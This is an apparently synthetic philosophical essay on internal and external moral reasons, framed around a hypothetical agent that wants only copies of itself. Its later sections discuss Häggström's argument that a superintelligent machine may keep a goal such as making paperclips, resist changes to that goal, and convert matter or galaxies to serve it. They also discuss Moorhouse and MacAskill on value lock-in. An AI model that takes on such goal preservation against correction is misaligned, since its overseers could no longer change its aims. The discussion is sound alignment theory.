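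In 1972 Foot pointed out that people don't withdraw rules of etiquette either. A rule that guests should answer formal invitations in writing still applies to a guest who finds etiquette silly, but he may have no reason to follow it. Foot thought that moral requirements, too, can apply to someone whatever he wants without giving him a reason to follow them. On her view the copier breaks a requirement that applies to it, and people can call it a villain, but it isn't being inconsistent or irrational. Women in Parenthesis (2021), a project on Foot and her contemporaries, explains that in Foot's view someone who ignores morality is still immoral or amoral, and others can still condemn what he does.

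The obvious objection is that morality seems inescapable in a way that etiquette does not. Foot replied that feeling we *have* to do what morality requires doesn't show that everyone has a reason to do it, just as people can feel as if they are falling when they aren't moving. She admitted that her view was unsettling. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020), a paper on Foot and the amoralist, quotes her remark that there was "an element of deception" in the official line about morality. But she thought decent people could live without the deception. She said that the citizens of Leningrad held out under siege only because of their shared loyalty to the city, and that people could likewise see themselves as volunteers in a common moral cause.

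That may reassure people who worry that their neighbours will defect, but the copier never volunteered. Foot later abandoned the view.

Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons That Matter*, reaches a similar result in different words. He holds that a reason explains why an act would be good in some respect, and that "good" means serving some end. The rules and aims of chess generate chess reasons, and there are likewise legal reasons, reasons of etiquette and even reasons of organised crime. The copier therefore has a reason to stop, relative to the ends of morality. This formally puts Finlay on Parfit's side. But he adds that a reason matters to an agent only if it connects with something the agent cares about, and the copier's moral reasons do not.

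Reasons that don't matter to an agent may still matter to others. Finlay imagines a man who has lost the love of his life and no longer cares what happens to him. His future wellbeing gives him reasons to stay alive, and these matter to his friend though not to him. Condemning a monster is similar, except that the person condemning him cares about the victims. Finlay thinks Williams's view is jarring because Williams judges which reasons matter from the monster's point of view, which people who care about the victims don't need to adopt.

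If any end can generate reasons, the copier also has reasons to harm people, since harm serves its copying. A reviewer put a similar objection to Finlay. In the reviewer's example, two sadists agree that Hitler had a reason to order the Holocaust, because it caused so much pain, and on Finlay's theory their claim is true relative to their end. Finlay answers that the claim sounds appalling because when the rest of us repeat it, we imply that we share their end. This explains well why no decent person would say it, but it doesn't make the claim false, as the reviewer wanted. Finlay suspects that philosophers want this because it comforts them to think that a villain is at least making a mistake.

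Finlay also suggests that Foot, Mackie and Williams were all trying to express the same "fugitive thought". Foot denied that moral requirements always give reasons. Mackie allowed that they do but denied that anyone must heed them, and Williams denied that such reasons exist. If Finlay is right, much of their disagreement is about which word does not apply to an agent that morality cannot move. The disagreement with Parfit and Scanlon is more than verbal, because Parfit and Scanlon think the copier is ignoring something that counts against what it does, whether or not anybody cares.

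### Terrible, but not wrong

Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that some agents fall outside moral requirements altogether. Lomasky points out in *Harman's Moral Relativism* that this thesis covers only one class of moral judgements, which Harman called inner judgements. They include the judgements that someone ought not to have done something and that it was wrong of him to do it. Harman thought inner judgements imply that the agent has reasons to act otherwise and that the speaker endorses those reasons. Calling someone evil, or an event terrible, implies neither.

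Harman's evidence was partly about what sounds odd. It seems too weak to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, but it doesn't sound odd to call him evil. Harman explained this by saying that "ought not to have" implies that moral considerations could have motivated the person, and that they could not have motivated Hitler.

But a statement can sound odd because it is an understatement. It would be bizarre to call a massacre inconsiderate, though it would certainly be true. "He ought not to have done it" may sound odd for the same reason, since people usually say it about minor lapses. So the oddness doesn't show that the judgement is false.

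In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman describes a case much closer to the copier, one he has put to his classes. Martians land on Earth. No human weapon can hurt them, they don't care about human beings, and they have no reason not to harm us. Harman asks whether it might still be wrong of them to harm us, and uses the answer to test whether someone is intuitively a relativist. The question helps separate Harman from Foot, who could agree that the Martians have no reason to refrain and still say that harming us is wrong. It can't be used against Parfit, who would deny that the Martians have no reason to refrain.

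According to a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), this kind of relativism requires that one person be subject to a moral demand that another is not, and that no deeper demand on both of them explain the difference. It isn't relativism to say that drivers must keep left in Britain and right in France, because all of them should follow the local rules. Harman thinks that the carer must spare the innocent but the copier need not, and that no deeper demand applies to both.

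### If moral claims are untrue

Richard Joyce went further in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), arguing that all claims that an act is morally wrong are untrue, a view philosophers call an error theory. He accepted that a requirement gives the people it applies to a reason to comply, and that people's reasons depend in some way on their desires. He also thought that anyone who makes a moral claim presupposes that it holds for everyone, whatever they want. If reasons depend on desires, he argued, no requirement can meet that condition.

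Joyce agreed with Foot that some rules bind people who have no reason to follow them. He imagined a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules forbid him to throw sand in his opponent's eyes, but he has every reason to throw it if that will save his life. Joyce thought that moral claims are supposed to have more authority than this. If someone said that murder was forbidden only in the way sand-throwing is, most people would think he had left out what matters.

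Foot could accept this as a description of what people assume, since she too found some deception in the official line. She and Joyce differ over whether morality survives without the assumption. Joyce thinks that "wrong" is like "phlogiston", the name for a substance that burning things were supposed to release. When chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, they dropped the word rather than use it for something else. But people went on believing in atoms after learning that they can be divided. If people became convinced that the copier had no reason to stop but still called its acts wrong, for much the same purposes as before, "wrong" would look more like "atom".

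Joyce's error theory also goes further than the copier's case seems to require. It implies that a carer's betrayal of a sick partner isn't morally wrong, even though the carer may have strong reasons against it. A philosopher worried only about the copier can accept Foot's view or Harman's instead.

### What blame assumes about its target

Whether an agent deserves blame is a separate question from whether it acted wrongly. A child or a delirious person, for example, may do wrong without deserving blame.

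Gardner's *Why Blame?* quotes Williams's statement of an argument from blame to external reasons. People blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to care about her. If blame implies that he had a reason to behave differently, that reason must be external. Williams answers the argument in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989).

Williams agrees that what he calls focused blame treats its target as having had a reason to act differently. "You ought to have helped her" is like advice that arrives too late, and advice has to start from what the other person cares about. This seems to put the husband beyond blame. Williams's solution is that blame can be *proleptic*, meaning that it treats something as already true in the hope of making it true.

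1. His friends tell him that he had a reason to treat his wife better. Taken literally, this is false, since nothing in his S supported it.
2. He does, however, want the respect of people he respects, and his friends are among them.
3. Their blame shows him what they expect.
4. He now has a motive to treat her better, so he has a reason to do so.

Queloz reports that the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed this idea to explain how claims that look external can work for an internalist. The speaker hopes that making the claim will help make it true.

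Step 4 gives the husband a reason from now on, but not for last year, when he neglected his wife, and his friends blame him for that neglect. Williams concedes that it may not have been true that he had a reason then. The account explains why blaming people can be worthwhile, but it still bases blame partly on a fiction. It also covers fewer people than ordinary blame does. Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, presents proleptic reasons as Williams's response to the worry that limiting blame to people with suitable motives conflicts with how widely we ordinarily blame.

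Gardner argues that at least some blame survives even if there are no external reasons. People can hold an act against someone, and think worse of him for it, without telling him that he had a reason to do otherwise.

### Blaming the bargainer and the copier

Blame can influence the bargainer by showing it that breaking promises is against its interests, since it values others' good opinion only for what it brings. Williams describes blame working differently on the husband, who wants respect. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, examines how far blame's effect depends on that desire.

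Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, calls this punitive blame. His example is Walter Sobchak in the film *The Big Lebowski*, who smashes up a car to teach a teenager not to steal from him and his friend. Walter would be content if the boy never saw that theft is unjust but was too frightened to steal again. A bargainer that knew about Walter's temper would have had a reason not to steal from him, but the reason would concern its own safety and would disappear whenever it was sure that nobody would find out.

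Bagley contrasts Walter with Margaret Schlegel in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret's husband, Henry Wilcox, refuses to let her sister, who has taken a lover, spend a night in his late first wife's house, although he was unfaithful to that wife. Margaret is furious and demands that he see the connection. If he gave in only to keep the peace, without understanding why his refusal was cruel, it would be worthless to her. When he accuses her of blackmail, her anger ends and she decides to leave him.

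Anger like Margaret's is puzzling. If Henry would see her point after thinking clearly, he seems to need help more than hostility. If he never would, it seems futile to demand that he understand. Bagley answers that sound deliberation can sometimes go either way. Henry's values may leave open how much weight he should give to fairness, and Margaret's anger is a demand that he settle the matter her way. One can still ask why this openness justifies hostility and not just insistence. Bagley says that Margaret is also ready to oppose Henry if he refuses, which explains some of the hostility but perhaps not all.

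The copier has no such openness. It is what Bagley, following Williams, calls a hard case, someone whose attitudes give him no sound route to the considerations he ignores. Bagley thinks contempt may be an appropriate response to a hard case, and so may outrage meant to enlist other people's support. But he thinks it is inappropriate to keep demanding that a hard case understand, because this gives the offender a kind of power over the person he has hurt.

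That is a good reason for the copier's victims to give up their anger for their own sake. It is a weaker reason to think the anger was ever inappropriate, since they are angry about what the copier did, not about its chances of improvement. Bagley's argument also doesn't depend on internalism. If Parfit is right, the victims can truthfully tell the copier that it had a reason to spare them, but the copier still cannot appreciate that reason.

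### Wicked because it lacks the reason

In *Not by Reasons Alone*, Manne (2011) argues that lacking moral reasons is part of what makes someone wicked. Many philosophers instead treat this lack as a loophole that might let the wicked escape criticism.

Manne separates prescriptions, which tell an agent what to do, from evaluations, which judge what the agent is like. She takes reasons to be the basis for potentially apt prescriptions, and thinks that some people are almost literally deaf to moral instruction. Instructing such a person would be pointless, but an evaluation can still be correct. One could also combine the two kinds of "ought" and say that the copier ought to be the sort of agent that ought to stop. The first "ought" evaluates the copier, and the second is a prescription that doesn't yet apply to it. Williams made a similar point in 2001 about the husband, who can't deflect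 criticism by pointing out that his wife's unhappiness gives him no reason, because his lack of that reason is what is wrong with him.

Parfit objected that calling cruel people vicious or callous is a much weaker criticism if we must admit that they had no reason to act differently. He is right that we would then no longer be accusing them of overlooking a reason. But the criticism still accurately describes how they regard other people, and it gives everyone else grounds for shunning or stopping them.

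The comparison with deafness causes more trouble for Manne. Nobody blames deaf people for not hearing, and a landslide can't follow moral instructions either, so wickedness must take more than being unable to respond to moral instruction. The copier differs from a landslide because it knows that its victims are in pain and goes ahead because their pain doesn't matter to it. If wickedness is that kind of indifference, being unable to respond to moral instruction is no excuse.

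Still, "wicked" fits a callous human being better. Manne thinks moral sensitivity is mainly a matter of recognising the social relationships between people, including that of being fellow human beings. A man who is cruel to his wife fails to recognise a relationship he is already in. The copier may never have had any relationship with its victims except that of predator to prey. People who think wickedness involves betraying such a bond may find the copier merely dangerous, even though it does more harm.

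### When reasoning with an agent fails

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams distinguished two ways in which people can relate to one another. They can share enough dispositions to help each other reach practical conclusions, or one group can use force or threats to constrain another. Only the second is possible with the copier. But its neighbours' moral reasons don't depend on whether it has any, so if it can suffer, they may still have reason not to hurt it more than they must.

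Suppose a raid brings the copier 40 extra copies, but its neighbours will destroy 100 if they identify the raider. On average, the copier gains from raiding as long as the chance of identification is below 40%. If the neighbours also give the copier supplies worth 15 copies for every season it stays at home, raiding is the better option only when the chance is below 25%. The supplies therefore let the neighbours deter raids with a less careful watch, though they may encourage other copiers to threaten raids in the hope of receiving supplies too. Outrage also helps, because victims who warn one another make identification more likely, whether or not the copier cares what they think of it.

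Agreements can work in the same way. Harman thought that morality rests on implicit bargaining between people of unequal power. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others. The weak would also like a strong duty to help those in need, but the strong would do most of the helping and get little in return. So the parties settle on a strict duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. Harman thought this explains why most people think injuring someone is worse than failing to save them. On his account, these requirements apply to an agent only if it intends to keep the agreement as long as others do. They don't apply to a copier that agrees while planning to cheat, and it will comply only as long as breaking the agreement would lose it copies.

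Harman's Martians don't even need a truce, since nobody can hurt them and they may want nothing that humans could offer. An externalist could truthfully tell them that they have a reason to leave people alone. If that didn't move them, she would have to look for a threat or an offer that did, as an internalist would from the start.

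## What external reasons would change about the future

If Parfit and Scanlon are right, every agent that will ever live has a reason not to torment others. The copier would already have this reason, yet it goes on harming its victims. So becoming convinced of externalism doesn't by itself give someone grounds to expect a better future.

For a moral reason to change what future agents do, four things have to happen:

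1. The reason exists.
2. The agents believe that it exists.
3. The belief moves them, strongly enough to prevail over their other motives.
4. Agents with this motive survive competition with agents who lack it.

Externalism establishes only that the reason exists. Parfit also hoped that people would come to believe in such reasons, but the reasons could exist even if people never did. He didn't think any moral argument was bound to move everyone. A true moral belief can also die out along with the creatures who act on it, as it would in the port.

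### Häggström's conditions for a machine

Häggström gives a similar list for a superintelligent machine. He was replying to Müller and Cannon, who doubted that such a machine would destroy humanity for a trivial goal like making paperclips. They argued that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also reason about ethics better than people do, so it would see that the plan was wrong and change its goal. Häggström answers that we can rely on this only if three claims are true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it will be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

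His conditions correspond roughly to the existence of the reason, belief in it and motivation. However, an agent who is able to learn something might never look into it.

Häggström shows why motivation needs a separate condition with the example of a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. Someone might prove to the machine that killing all humans would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could accept the proof and carry on, because the proof has nothing to do with Go.

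The machine might instead ask whether its goal is a good one. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and by that criterion it should nearly always keep the goal it has. In an exception he describes, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and its paperclips, but offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of them if the maximizer takes up ecosystem preservation. The maximizer agrees and rewrites its goal. Like the bargainer that takes a drug to become a carer, it acquires a new motive for the sake of the old one.

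Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips, and if the Tall Order is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine can't. The copier's story has the same assumption built in, since the copier is stipulated to understand everything and still want only copies. So neither example proves that such an agent is possible, but externalism doesn't show that it is impossible either.

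Häggström doesn't include competition in his list, and for a single machine with no serious rivals he may not need to. Once the machine had a moral goal, it would have the same grounds for protecting that goal as the paperclip maximizer had for protecting its own. A machine with many rivals would also have to keep up with those that had no moral goal.

Even a machine that met every condition might not be good for human beings. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine might turn all available matter into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently, which probably wouldn't be human brains. Häggström cites a compromise, suggested by Bostrom, of reserving the Milky Way for humans and their descendants and converting the other galaxies.

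Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI system would have an ethics of its own if it could work out which principles it should follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Such a system could still arrive at false principles, so an ethics of its own wouldn't guarantee that it recognised any external reason.

### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

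In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely it is that most people with power will converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to try to bring about such a future. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are interested in people who want to do what is best, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who fights racism because she hates racism might happen to be doing what is best, but she wouldn't change course if she learned that something else was better. The carer doesn't obviously want to do what is best in this sense either. It cares about its partners, and might not be at all interested in a proof that it should care about something else.

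They think that moral realism makes true belief more likely. If there is a correct view, something may draw people, and perhaps aliens and AI systems, towards it from many different starting points. But realism also makes it less likely that the belief will motivate people, because the correct view may be very strange, and nothing ensures that it resembles what people already want.

If no moral view is correct independently of people's attitudes, morality is likely to be closer to what each person wants, but people are less likely to agree. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure may disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect people to settle such questions in the same way if there is no fact to discover.

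Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider judgement internalism, which they call "internalism". If it is true, people who learn the correct morality will be moved by it, so they may avoid learning it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity. If judgement internalism is false, people may readily learn the correct morality and not act on it, as when someone agrees that she ought to give more but doesn't.

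So judgement internalism may only shift the obstacle from acting on moral beliefs to forming them. Suppose that if it is true, agents have only a 0.3 chance of forming the correct moral belief, because they avoid it, but those who form it have a 0.9 chance of acting on it. Suppose that if it is false, these chances are 0.9 and 0.3 respectively. Either way, agents have a 0.27 chance of acting on a true moral belief.

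An agent can avoid a moral argument without being irrational by its own standards. If a near-copier expected that studying its victims' pain would turn it into a carer, it would also expect to make fewer copies, so it would have a reason not to study their pain. The copier in the story has already heard every argument, but real agents could stop listening long before that, and competition might favour those that did.

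Wealth could make it easier to motivate people to do good. People benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, so a very rich person with even a weak wish to do good might spend most of her money on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force but doubt that it is decisive. They estimate that the world's billionaires could expect their wealth to return about $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or around 6%. Some selfish desires also don't weaken as they are satisfied. An agent might want twice as many galaxies twice as much, and the copier wants copies in this way.

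Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "blocker" for anything that could prevent a good outcome even when nearly everyone holds the correct moral view. Evolution is one, since competition could still determine the future. Suppose ten colonies all think it wrong to strip an inhabited moon for materials. If one does it anyway and grows faster than the others, its descendants may come to control most of the settled region.

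If most agents never converge, those who do may still be able to bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a more likely route to a very good future than general agreement, because one group may care a great deal about something that matters little to others. An environmentalist group might keep the Earth, for instance, while a group that wanted to spread happiness as widely as possible settled distant galaxies. Copiers would be difficult trading partners because they would want every galaxy. They could also threaten to make victims suffer unless the carers gave them what they wanted. This threat would work only because the carers responded to suffering.

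### Putting invented numbers on the steps

Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on each step. Suppose external reasons exist and agents have a 0.6 chance of coming to believe in them. If they do, the belief has a 0.5 chance of moving them, and if it moves them, the motive has a 0.4 chance of surviving competition. The chance that all three happen is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Agents might also turn out moral in some other way. The villagers, for example, could become carers without thinking about external reasons. Suppose the chance of this is 0.2 if the first route fails. The total chance of moral agents is then 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.296 if externalism is true. If it is false, only the other route remains and the chance is 0.2, so the truth of externalism adds 0.096.

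The table shows what happens when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Chance that the external-reasons route succeeds | Moral agents if externalism is true | Moral agents if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.296 | 0.2 |
| Nearly all agents find the truth (0.95) | 0.19 | 0.352 | 0.2 |
| Belief always moves agents (1) | 0.24 | 0.392 | 0.2 |
| Competition is mild (0.9 survive) | 0.27 | 0.416 | 0.2 |
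| Competition is fierce (0.05 survive) | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.2 |
| Agents are likely to be moral anyway (0.7) | 0.12 | 0.736 | 0.7 |

The difference externalism makes is the chance that its route succeeds multiplied by the chance that agents would not have been moral anyway. This difference is small when competition is fierce, because the route almost never succeeds, and when agents are likely to be moral anyway, because they hardly need it. It is largest when competition is mild enough for moral motives to last but wouldn't have produced them by itself.

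The calculation leaves out several things, including that the two routes probably succeed in the same conditions. If competition is mild enough for agents moved by external reasons to survive, ordinary carers are likely to survive too. Suppose the overall chance that agents would have been moral anyway stays at 0.2, but is 0.6 in the cases where the external-reasons route succeeds. Externalism then adds only 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048, half as much as before.

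A more serious problem is that even if externalism is false, agents may become convinced that it is true, be moved by that conviction and survive. If this happened as often as it would in a world with external reasons, the chance of moral agents would be 0.296 whether or not externalism is true.

Whether true beliefs would be more common than false ones depends on whether agents can detect external reasons. If moral reasoning leads to the truth as reliably as mathematical proof does, 0.6 could be a fair guess when external reasons exist and much too high when they don't. But if agents' starting points largely determine where their reasoning leads, the existence of external reasons makes very little difference.

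The result also depends on how much "moral" demands. If agents only have to refrain from tormenting others, competition could produce this in many ways, and 0.2 may even be too low. Moorhouse and MacAskill have a much more demanding target in mind, a future that achieves most of the value it could. They compare it to a small island that a crew is unlikely to reach unless someone is steering for it. The crew might still get there if they all did their jobs for the pay, just as animals evolved flight without anyone aiming at it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect motives that aren't aimed at the target to be enough. The chance of reaching it without the external-reasons route might then be 0.01 instead of 0.2. If that route still succeeded with a chance of 0.12, the total would be about 0.13, thirteen times as high as without it. But the route would probably also be harder to complete,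 because agents would have to learn much more than that torment is wrong.

Finally, the totals count every failure as equally bad. Someone moved by a false moral belief may do more harm than someone who has never thought about morality, so a world of passionate but mistaken agents may be worse than a world of bargainers. It is also unclear what it means to assign a probability to externalism. If externalism is true, it is presumably true in every possible world, so the two columns of totals describe what someone should expect if she became convinced of one view or the other, not two ways the world might have gone. Häggström raises a similar doubt about assigning a probability to his Tall Order, and thinks a crude argument doesn't need to resolve it.

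### A standard that nobody applies

If externalism is true, there is a standard by which a future can be a failure even if nobody living in it would say so. This holds however unlikely the other steps are.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. But people could design digital beings that never complain and even enjoy their servitude. In a future that contained only copiers and servants of this kind, the copiers would get their copies, the servants would be content, and sound deliberation wouldn't lead any of them to want something else. On Williams's view, nobody in that future would have a reason to change it, whereas on Parfit's view they may all have one. If there is something bad about lives of contented servitude, it gives the copiers a reason to stop creating them.

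Internalists can still condemn this future, and someone alive today can do so before any copiers exist. She doesn't have to wait to learn what the copiers value, just as she doesn't have to adopt Caligula's values to judge him. Her judgement still applies after everyone who shares it has died, because she is judging that future by her own values.

She does lose something if externalism is false, though. Suppose a coherent, well-informed contemporary of hers has thought it through and is happy for the copiers to take over. Street would say that he needn't be mistaken, but Parfit would say that he is mistaken about what matters. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, as Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, an outcome is better if and only if you prefer it, so the same future can be a success by his standard and a failure by hers.

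A standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes may also condemn things its supporters like. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Families have become much smaller over the last two hundred years, and most people welcome this. On the total utilitarian view, the change may have been an enormous loss, since the United States alone might now have more than a billion people enjoying life if each woman had continued to have at least four children. If externalism is true, people who hope the future will meet the correct standard can't assume that their own way of life does.

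The standard is not idle, because people alive now can use it to choose between futures, even though it will change nothing that happens after the last person who cares has died. Parfit would add that it can matter whether victims suffer even if the standard never influences anyone.

### Parfit's fear of a wasted life

Parfit thought much more than this was at stake. In *On What Matters* he wrote that if there were no irreducible normative truths, he and two earlier moral philosophers, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, "would have wasted much of our lives". Externalism doesn't require irreducible truths, which are truths we can't restate in non-normative terms. Finlay, for example, accepts external reasons but explains them by the ends that acts would serve.

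Parfit opens *Normativity* with a story about the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare that helps explain Parfit's own fear. A young Swiss guest of Hare's had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare told him that people use the word "matters" to express concern. The guest was concerned about several things, so he couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered, and the next morning he ate a hearty breakfast. Parfit thinks Hare overlooked another use of the word. The guest wanted to know whether anything really mattered, and Hare could have reminded him that suffering really matters.

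Hare's cure for his guest's despair would also have worked on a copier. If a copier began to despair, Hare could have pointed out that it was concerned about having more copies, and it would have gone back to making them with renewed energy. Parfit would say that it still hadn't learned whether the copies mattered. Mackie's view suggests a more worrying possibility, that Parfit is right about what people mean by "matters" and Hare is right that nothing in the world fits that meaning. In that case, the guest's despair would have been justified, and Hare would have talked him out of it by using "matters" in a different sense.

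Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, argues that Parfit's life wasn't wasted whichever of them is right about what it is for something to matter. His argument is roughly this:

1. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is one of the last century's most important contributions to progress on questions about how to act.
2. Progress on such questions is one of the things that matter most.
3. A life that includes so important a contribution to what matters most has not been wasted.
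4. So Parfit's life has not been wasted.

The argument has no premise about irreducible truths. Schroeder accepts that it would be in trouble if nothing mattered or if there were no progress in ethics, but his own view has neither consequence. He thinks some things matter and that philosophers can explain what mattering consists in without using normative terms. If the explanation conflicted with the fact that things matter, he would give up the explanation. Parfit thought they did conflict, so this wouldn't have reassured him. Schroeder also thinks Parfit's fear should make people cautious about his judgement here, since it is hard to think clearly about a question when you believe the value of your life depends on the answer.

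Williams died in 2003, before Parfit published this claim, but his work suggests an answer. In *Persons, character and morality* he argued that people's deepest projects give them a reason to go on living. Parfit cared intensely about his own projects, which were philosophical. Williams would probably ask what it adds to say that they also mattered regardless of whether anybody cared. Parfit's response, as Schroeder describes it, was that philosophers such as Williams lacked the concept they would need to disagree with him. Williams could reply that someone can understand a concept without finding a use for it.

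Street replied to Parfit in a collection of essays on his views. She accepts that there are truths about what matters and that people have some idea of what they are. She denies only that these truths hold independently of everyone's attitudes. On her view, the people Parfit cared about and his work did matter, because he and others valued them. According to a review in Australian Book Review, all the contributors agreed that some things matter and that Parfit's life had not been wasted. One contributor, Larry Temkin, added that even if people invent ethics, it matters what they invent.

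These replies are convincing about Parfit himself, whose work helped other people think about questions they cared about. They are less reassuring about a future without people who care about such questions. If what matters depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging, a copier that fills a galaxy with copies can truly say that it has done something very important. Parfit, however, could say that it had wasted both its life and the galaxy.

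### Reasons to shape successors

People alive now can try to influence what their successors care about without first settling this dispute. At the end of *Internal and external reasons*, Williams asks whether it is rational for a society to bring people up with motives such as a sense of fairness, and answers that it is, as far as the question is intelligible. He may hesitate because, on his view, rationality depends on an agent's motives, and it isn't clear that a society has any. He is more definite about individuals, saying that we certainly have reason to encourage these dispositions in others, for instance because we have them ourselves.

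This reason doesn't depend on anything in the successors' motivational sets. A fair-minded woman who wants people to do their share presumably wants them to keep doing it after her death, so she has a reason to teach her children to be fair. If she had raised them as bargainers, they might have had no reason to be fair, but that doesn't weaken her reason not to raise them that way. Similarly, the carer has a reason to bring up carers, because it cares about its partners and its successors will be dealing with them.

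The bargainer also has a reason to encourage fairness, because it does better among fair people. But that reason covers only its own dealings, so it has no reason to care how people behave after its death. The copier has a reason to make sure that its copies also want only copies. This reason has the same form as the fair-minded woman's reason and the paperclip maximizer's reason for keeping its goal. On Williams's view, each of them is right to pass on what it cares about. Parfit would say that only the woman is right to do so, and that the copier has a reason to bring up carers even though it will never do it.

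People can shape their successors by means other than upbringing. In the port, where r is 0.2, helpers fall behind non-helpers by 0.4 units of fitness at each meeting. If people could raise r to 0.4, perhaps by keeping public records of who had helped whom, helpers would gain an advantage of 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and helping would spread. The people who introduced the records would need to have some concern for their descendants' partners or be moved by a belief in external reasons, but the change would work even if the descendants had neither. Because it would favour helping whatever the motive, it might still fill the port with bargainers.

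On both views, people who already care about others have reason to act before such concern becomes rare. Internalists may see more urgency in this, because on Williams's view no moral reasons would remain if the last agents with any concern for others died out. On Parfit's view the reasons would remain, and some later agent might recognise them, though nobody could count on it.

### When successors disagree

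The internal and external views of reasons give different answers when successors reject what their predecessors taught them. Suppose a community of carers has brought up descendants who are better informed and reason better than it does, and these descendants conclude that caring more about your own partners than about strangers is a prejudice. Should the carers defer to them?

Parfit would have to take the disagreement seriously, because the descendants may have noticed a reason that the carers missed. But he wouldn't have to side with them automatically, since a view that spread because it helped its holders multiply deserves less deference than one they reached by argument. He could also agree with Chappell that an agent is sometimes entitled to trust its own starting point over that of an equally clever opponent.

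On Williams's view, the carers should ask whether sound deliberation from their own motives would lead them to their descendants' conclusion. If the descendants started with similar motives and have thought for longer, their conclusion is good evidence that it would. The carers can be wrong about their own reasons, so they have grounds to listen. But if the descendants reached that conclusion only because they started from different motives, the carers haven't overlooked anything. They may still want their descendants to live as they choose, out of respect or affection.

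Often, then, both views recommend listening to the same people. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would spend the money on someone else, because you could no longer justify favouring your partner. If sound deliberation from what you now care about would lead you there, Williams has to say that you already have some reason to spend the money differently, however alien the idea seems. But reflection may also change you in ways that deliberation from your present motives doesn't require, and in that case, on his view, your future self's opinion gives you no reason. Parfit would ask whether your future self had got closer to the truth.

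Neither answer makes it likely that people will defer. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would reject the advice of a wiser version of themselves, or find that version repellent. Explaining the arguments might not help. They compare it to telling a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters.

The difference between the views has larger consequences if people can fix the values of all later generations. Suppose they think their own values have a 0.3 chance of being correct. If they leave the future open, competition may take over, and then only near-copiers will remain. If it doesn't, their successors will reflect freely and have a 0.5 chance of reaching the correct values. If the chance that competition takes over is 0.25, leaving the future open gives a 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 chance of correct values, which is better than 0.3. If the chance of a takeover is 0.5, leaving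 the future open gives only 0.25, so fixing the present values is better. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a takeover is 0.4. So an externalist has some reason to control the future if she fears competition, and some reason to leave it open if she doubts her own values.

For the simplest kind of subjectivist, this calculation makes no sense, because there isn't a 0.7 chance that her own preferences are incorrect. Fixing them for everyone would guarantee the outcome she calls best, unless she also preferred that her successors be free. Williams's view falls between the two. On his view, she could have reason to leave room for correcting mistakes she would recognise after sound deliberation, but no reason to leave room for views she could never reach.

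Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even someone who expects different beings never to agree should act mainly as if broad agreement is possible, rather than seek power for herself, unless she can multiply her power enormously. They consider a person who has a billionth of the world's power and expects no agreement even under good conditions. If she increased her power a hundredfold, they estimate that she would make the future better, by her own lights, by about one millionth of what it would be worth if she controlled everything. Now suppose instead that humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly agree, that the chance of surviving is 80%, and that a surviving future would on average achieve 10% of its potential value. Increasing the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would then also be worth a millionth of the best possible future, and they think a person who devoted her life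 to it could do better than that.

The argument depends on whether different beings would agree, and externalism doesn't settle that. An externalist could think that moral reasons apply to everyone but that most future agents will never recognise them. She would then have about the same chance of a future she considers good as an internalist who expects no agreement. The difference is that she could be wrong about which values should have power.
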